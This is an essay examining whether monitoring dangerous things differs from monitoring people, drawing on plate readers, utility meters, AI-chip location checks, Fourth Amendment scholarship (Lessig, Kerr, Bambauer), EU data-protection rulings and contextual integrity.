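| Plate readers in Bavaria | Number plates | The vehicle register | Police, for a specific reason | Matches | A check by an officer |
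| Plate readers in Norfolk | Plates and the car's features | The vehicle register | The city, with 176 cameras | Everything, usually for 21 days | A stop, or a later lookup |
| Trackers on Maine lobster boats | Position every minute | The permit | Covers all federal permit holders | Tracks of every trip | No alarm; officials consult the tracks |
| Google's Location History, before July 2025 | Position every two minutes | The account | Police, by place and time | Everything | Names for the police |
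| Location checks on AI chips | A rough distance | A registry of chips | Covers the exported chips in the rules | Possibly each chip's location and user | Questions for the owner, perhaps an inspection |
| Cloud computing records | Chips rented, hours and power | The bill | The cloud company | Billing records | Questions for the customer |

The signals differ in how specific they are to the danger. A string of code from a known virus almost always means that the virus is present, while heavy electricity use often comes from air conditioning. One reading covers almost half a million people at an average city sewage site, about 300 at a dormitory, one household at a meter, and usually one person on a phone. Unlike a chip in a rack, a phone also moves with its owner.

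The rules for keeping the readings differ just as much, as the two plate-reader systems in the table show, and so do the rules on who may consult the readings.

These features vary independently, so an engineer can greatly improve one without changing the others. The FBI's vans carried some of the most specific instruments in the table, but the FBI sent them to a list of mostly Muslim sites. Maine tracks every captain alike, but its trackers record personal trips as well as fishing trips.

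### A search for one file

One view is that the distinction between monitoring things and monitoring people is real and depends on what an instrument can reveal. The law professor Lawrence Lessig gives a pure example in *Code version 2.0* (2006). The FBI releases a program that copies itself from computer to computer, searching each disk for one classified document that nobody may possess without clearance. If the program finds the document, it alerts the FBI. Otherwise it erases itself, and the computer's owner never notices.

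Lessig had discussed such a search in the book's first edition, in a passage that the law professor Jane Bambauer quotes in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024). He wrote that it "creates no disruption of ordinary life and finds only contraband". But it also searches everybody without suspicion. The officials who ransacked houses in the eighteenth century both disrupted people's lives and searched them without suspicion, so the framers of the Fourth Amendment never had to decide which harm they were forbidding. Lessig concludes that people now have to make that choice.

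Orin Kerr's answer favours the program. His article on data scanning, whose abstract appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026), proposes measuring a search by the information it exposes to human observers, whether directly or by implication. The amount of data the software scans matters much less. By this measure, a scan of a billion disks for one stolen file is a small search, because all it reveals about nearly everyone is that they don't have the file. A scan to identify everyone who attended a rally is a much larger search, because it also reveals who stayed away.

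Bambauer goes further and argues that a well-designed scan can increase privacy. In her *filtered dragnet*, police start from the details of a crime and search for the person responsible. They learn nothing until a match makes guilt highly probable, and even then they don't see irrelevant details. The scan can also clear people whom the police would otherwise have investigated. For example, if Sacramento's meters could have detected cannabis itself, deputies would have had no reason to visit Alfonso Nguyen.

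Matching traffic against malware signatures fits this position best, because hardly anything except malware produces a match and the software discards the rest of the traffic. Few other systems would meet Bambauer's conditions. A sack of fertiliser, a high electricity bill and a long AI training run all have common innocent explanations, so detecting any of them, even without error, still leaves guilt improbable.

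Even a search for a single file can be less specific than it looks. *Should We Allow Bulk Searching of Cloud Archives?*, on Schneier on Security, quotes a hypothetical by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Investigators find instructions for the Paris attacks on a perpetrator's laptop, and a junior prosecutor suggests having Google search the accounts of its 900 million Gmail users for copies. A match might expose a conspirator, but it might also expose a journalist who had received a leaked copy.

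People would also have to trust whoever writes the filter. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Jack Goldsmith argues that the US government could constitutionally monitor private networks for cyberattacks. He accepts the need for this trust, and would require congressional approval and mechanisms that credibly show the National Security Agency is not misusing its access.

Bambauer herself worries that a perfect filter would let police choose whom to punish. American criminal law covers so much minor conduct that almost everyone has probably broken some part of it, and poor detection has shielded people from the consequences. A filter that detected nearly every offence would remove that protection. She therefore wants courts to require police to use filtered dragnets even-handedly and to allow arrests only for conduct serious enough to deserve prison. Her argument applies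 to any list of dangerous things, because whether a reliable detector is benign depends on the law that defines what officers look for.

The FBI's radiation vans are the hardest case for this position. Their detectors revealed nothing about religion, and the same detectors used on a highway checked every driver alike. If the distinction depended on what the instrument could reveal, the two programmes would be equally harmless.

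### When the weather is personal data

Nadezhda Purtova argues in *The law of everything* (2018) that the legal distinction between personal and other data is collapsing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In 2007 an advisory body of European data protection authorities interpreted "relating to" very broadly. It concluded that information can relate to people because of its content, because someone uses it to evaluate or influence them, or because its use is likely to affect them, even slightly.

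Purtova applies this to Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. The city, the police and several companies fitted it with cameras, sound sensors, Wi-Fi tracking and a weather station. They wanted to predict and prevent trouble, for instance by changing the street lighting. The rainfall data went into the same database as everything else. The video and Wi-Fi data could identify visitors, and Purtova argues that the rainfall data related to them because the partners meant to use the database to influence their behaviour. She adds that sewer data would be personal for similar reasons if the partners monitored the sewer for signs of drug laboratories.

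Rainfall data can plausibly relate to people, because it can help the police decide how many officers to send on a Saturday night, and those officers will stop somebody. But all the identifying information comes from the other sensors, and a rain gauge on a farm records the same kind of data without relating to anybody. *Data protection law beyond identifiability?* examines the same street and finds that the project might largely escape the GDPR, because so much of its data concerns weather, air quality, sound and crowding rather than identifiable people.

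Purtova expects connected sensors to multiply until the GDPR's full set of duties applies to practically everything and nobody can comply. Instead of narrowing the definition of personal data, she would stop distinguishing it from other data, protect people whenever anybody processes data, and vary the degree of protection.

The EU's Court of Justice has not gone as far as Purtova. In *Breyer* (2016), the German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal websites storing their visitors' internet addresses. Only the internet provider knew which customer was using an address. The court held that the address could be personal data for the website's operator if the operator was reasonably likely to use legal means available to it to get the customer's name. German law appeared to provide such means, especially after a cyberattack, when the operator could ask the authorities to obtain the name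 from the provider. The address could therefore be linked to a person partly because the law provided a way to identify attackers.

Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* describes the *Breyer* test as relative and dependent on context. The Court of Justice of the European Union developed the test in September 2025, in a case about the failed bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some to the auditors Deloitte. According to the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not personal data for every holder in every case, because the coding may effectively prevent others from identifying anyone. But the Board could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them about the transfer regardless of whether Deloitte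 could identify them.

Van der Sloot and van Schendel (2024) write in *The Boundaries of Data* that the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. A researcher who receives flow records with coded addresses may have no realistic way to identify anyone, while the IT department that holds the login records can do so quickly. This contradicts both the claim that all data have become personal and DHS's claim that a record can be impersonal simply because it contains no names.

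### Names before and after an alarm

A simpler argument that the distinction collapses doesn't depend on data protection law. If a sensor detects a drum of chloroform, somebody still has to find the attacker eventually to stop the attack, so monitoring things looks like an indirect way of monitoring people.

Detecting a dangerous thing usually leads to a search for the person responsible, although an air filter or a blocked email can prevent harm without one. It doesn't follow that monitoring things is the same as monitoring people. A pathologist who finds arsenic in a corpse starts a search for a poisoner, but she hasn't been monitoring the town. The search will end with a person and may involve questioning many others, but her test created no record of what everyone else was doing.

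A system that names someone only after an alarm differs in kind from one that begins with everyone's name if investigators have to find the name elsewhere, but not if the system already holds information that identifies everyone and hides it until an alarm. Bostrom's freedom tag would name people only after an alarm, and Google withheld the names in *Chatrie* until the last step. In both systems, the operator has a record of everyone's movements before anything happens, and uncovering a name takes one further instruction.

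A practical test is whether a system's records can show where a particular woman was if she has never set off an alarm. The alarm records at a border checkpoint can't show whether she passed through last Tuesday, while Location History could have shown where her phone was that day. Bavaria's plate readers are a mixed case because they identify her car as it passes but delete the record a moment later. That fits the German court's view that deletion reduces the interference without removing it.

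Bambauer defends filtered searches but counts bulk collection among the practices most in need of reform. These views are compatible because she is concerned with what the police can access, and a bulk archive lets them pick a person first and look for an offence afterwards.

Naming people only after an alarm protects them much less if most alarms are false. Such a system still differs in kind from a register of everyone, but that difference would be little help to the 6,500 innocent households in the imaginary search for a weapon-maker.

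The rules on explosives precursors best fit the argument that the distinction collapses, because a seller can't judge whether a sack is dangerous without judging the buyer. City sewage is the hardest case for that argument, because officials can't treat one resident differently from another until they sample further up the pipes.

### Adding small facts together

If the sensor alone doesn't determine whether a system monitors things or people, the distinction may be one of degree and depend on the whole system. American judges came close to this idea with the *mosaic theory*, which treats a series of observations as a search even if none of them would be a search by itself. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) traces the theory to the appeals court decision in the GPS case that became *Jones*. Courts had previously examined each step of an investigation separately, but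 the appeals court considered all 28 days of tracking together.

Judge David Sentelle disagreed with his colleagues on that court. He reasoned that if a driver has no expectation of privacy in any one movement on the road, the driver has none in the movements combined: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." Lawfare's defence of the mosaic theory contrasts this with the other judges' view that the movements together reveal more than they do individually.

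Sentelle is right that zeros add up to zero, but each sighting of a car reveals more than nothing. If each sighting fits one resident in a hundred and the sightings are independent, three together fit only one in a million. Purtova cites a study of three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, in which 90% could be picked out from where they had been on four occasions. One payment at a bakery reveals almost nothing, but very few people visit the same four shops on the same four days.

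Kerr's criticism is more practical. He calls the theory an awkward halfway measure, because a method of surveillance becomes a search only when police use it enough, and nobody can say how much is enough. In one case, investigators tracked three cars shared by three heroin traffickers, one for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. If this amounted to a search, it is unclear which of the men could challenge the tracking of which car. Similarly, if the limit were seven days and police tracked someone for ten, a judge would have to decide whether to exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. Kerr expects the technology to be obsolete before courts have answered such questions. He would apply the same all-or-nothing rule that he recommends for plate readers, and leave finer limits to legislatures.

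The Supreme Court took a simpler approach in *Chatrie*, where two hours of phone location data were enough to count as a search. It rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far", so judges no longer need to count the days of phone location data. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may be the practical end of the mosaic theory, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it narrow and incremental. *Chatrie* did not decide how to treat number plates, where a single sighting reveals much less. As NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out, it also left open how to treat warrants for the names of everyone who typed certain search terms. That question matters for efforts to find bomb-makers through their searches.

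Kerr is probably right about judges, who have to decide afterwards whether the police exceeded a limit that nobody had set. But his objection is much weaker against people who design or regulate a monitoring system, because they can set a limit in advance. Police in New Hampshire know that the state's limit on keeping license plate scans is three minutes, even though it could as easily have been two or five.

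### The same reading in other hands

Sacramento's meters caused more trouble than Naperville's, even though Naperville's took readings four times as often, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, offers a better explanation in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Her theory of *contextual integrity* holds that information comes with expectations from the setting in which people disclose it, and that breaking those expectations violates privacy. A patient who tells a doctor about a rash doesn't mind if the doctor consults a specialist, but she would mind a great deal if the doctor told her employer the same thing.

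Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Data on a household's electricity use normally goes from the customer to the utility, which uses it for billing and running the grid. In Sacramento, the data also went to the police, who used it to look for suspects. The two cities' meters are the best argument for judging the whole system rather than the meter alone, because similar meters had such different consequences.

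Nissenbaum's theory also accounts for the cancer patients at the border, who told their doctors about their thyroids and then had to tell armed guards. The guards had a good reason to ask, and the theory allows a new flow of information if it serves important values better than the old one. But someone has to weigh those values, which is harder than checking who received the data. A new technology such as chip tracking may have no settled expectations to start from. A government can also create expectations by announcing them, as the EINSTEIN login notice does.

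### What false alarms cost the innocent

Bambauer's *Hassle* (2015) offers a measure of how much trouble a system causes people who have done nothing, which neither the mosaic theory nor contextual integrity provides. She asks why a judge would refuse to let police search every dormitory room at Harvard if a sound study showed that 60% of the rooms contained illegal drugs, since a 60% chance of finding drugs should be enough for a warrant. She thinks the real reason is that police would search the rooms of about 2,400 of the 6,000 students for nothing. The usual answer is that the evidence doesn't concern any particular student, but she finds this unconvincing because all suspicion rests on probabilities.

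Bambauer therefore uses two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of searches that find evidence. The *hassle rate* is the chance that an innocent person in the relevant population will be stopped or searched. The two can be very different, as they are in some of the earlier examples if every alarm leads to a stop or a visit.

| Example | Hit rate | Hassle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every dormitory room at Harvard | 60% | 100% |
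| A drug dog, if one car in 100 contains drugs | 7% | 12.5% |
| Imaginary checks on chips in data centres | 83% | 1% |
| Imaginary checks on chips in homes and offices | 0.5% | 1% |
| Radiation detectors at a border | Almost zero | About 0.04% |

The border detectors have a terrible hit rate, but they bother very few travellers. That seems acceptable for a search that might find a nuclear bomb. The burden is uneven, however, and falls mostly on patients. The FBI's vans presumably had a tiny hassle rate across Washington as a whole and a much higher one among its mosques.

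Bambauer suggests that police could limit hassle by following up only a random share of alarms. Her example is software that accurately spots drug sales on security cameras and would otherwise lead to too many searches. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes limiting the number of searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. Either rule would force officers to use their searches carefully, and random selection would also stop them from concentrating on one group.

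These limits suit common crimes better than catastrophes. Police who ignore half of the alarms about drug sales will still catch plenty of dealers, but if they ignore half of the alarms about engineered viruses, they may miss the only one that matters. For rare and terrible dangers, the authorities have to follow up every alarm, so they can reduce the burden only with a more accurate instrument or a gentler follow-up. Testing the same parcel again, for example, takes up an afternoon of its owner's time, while a visit from armed deputies can do lasting harm.

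Google's Location History is the hardest case for the view that everything depends on the whole system. Google's procedure for giving police the data had many of the features this view recommends, including a warrant and a short time period. The Supreme Court still held that obtaining the data was a search, because of what the records could reveal. Safeguards on access could affect only whether the search was reasonable. Google later removed the problem at its source by deciding to stop keeping the archive.
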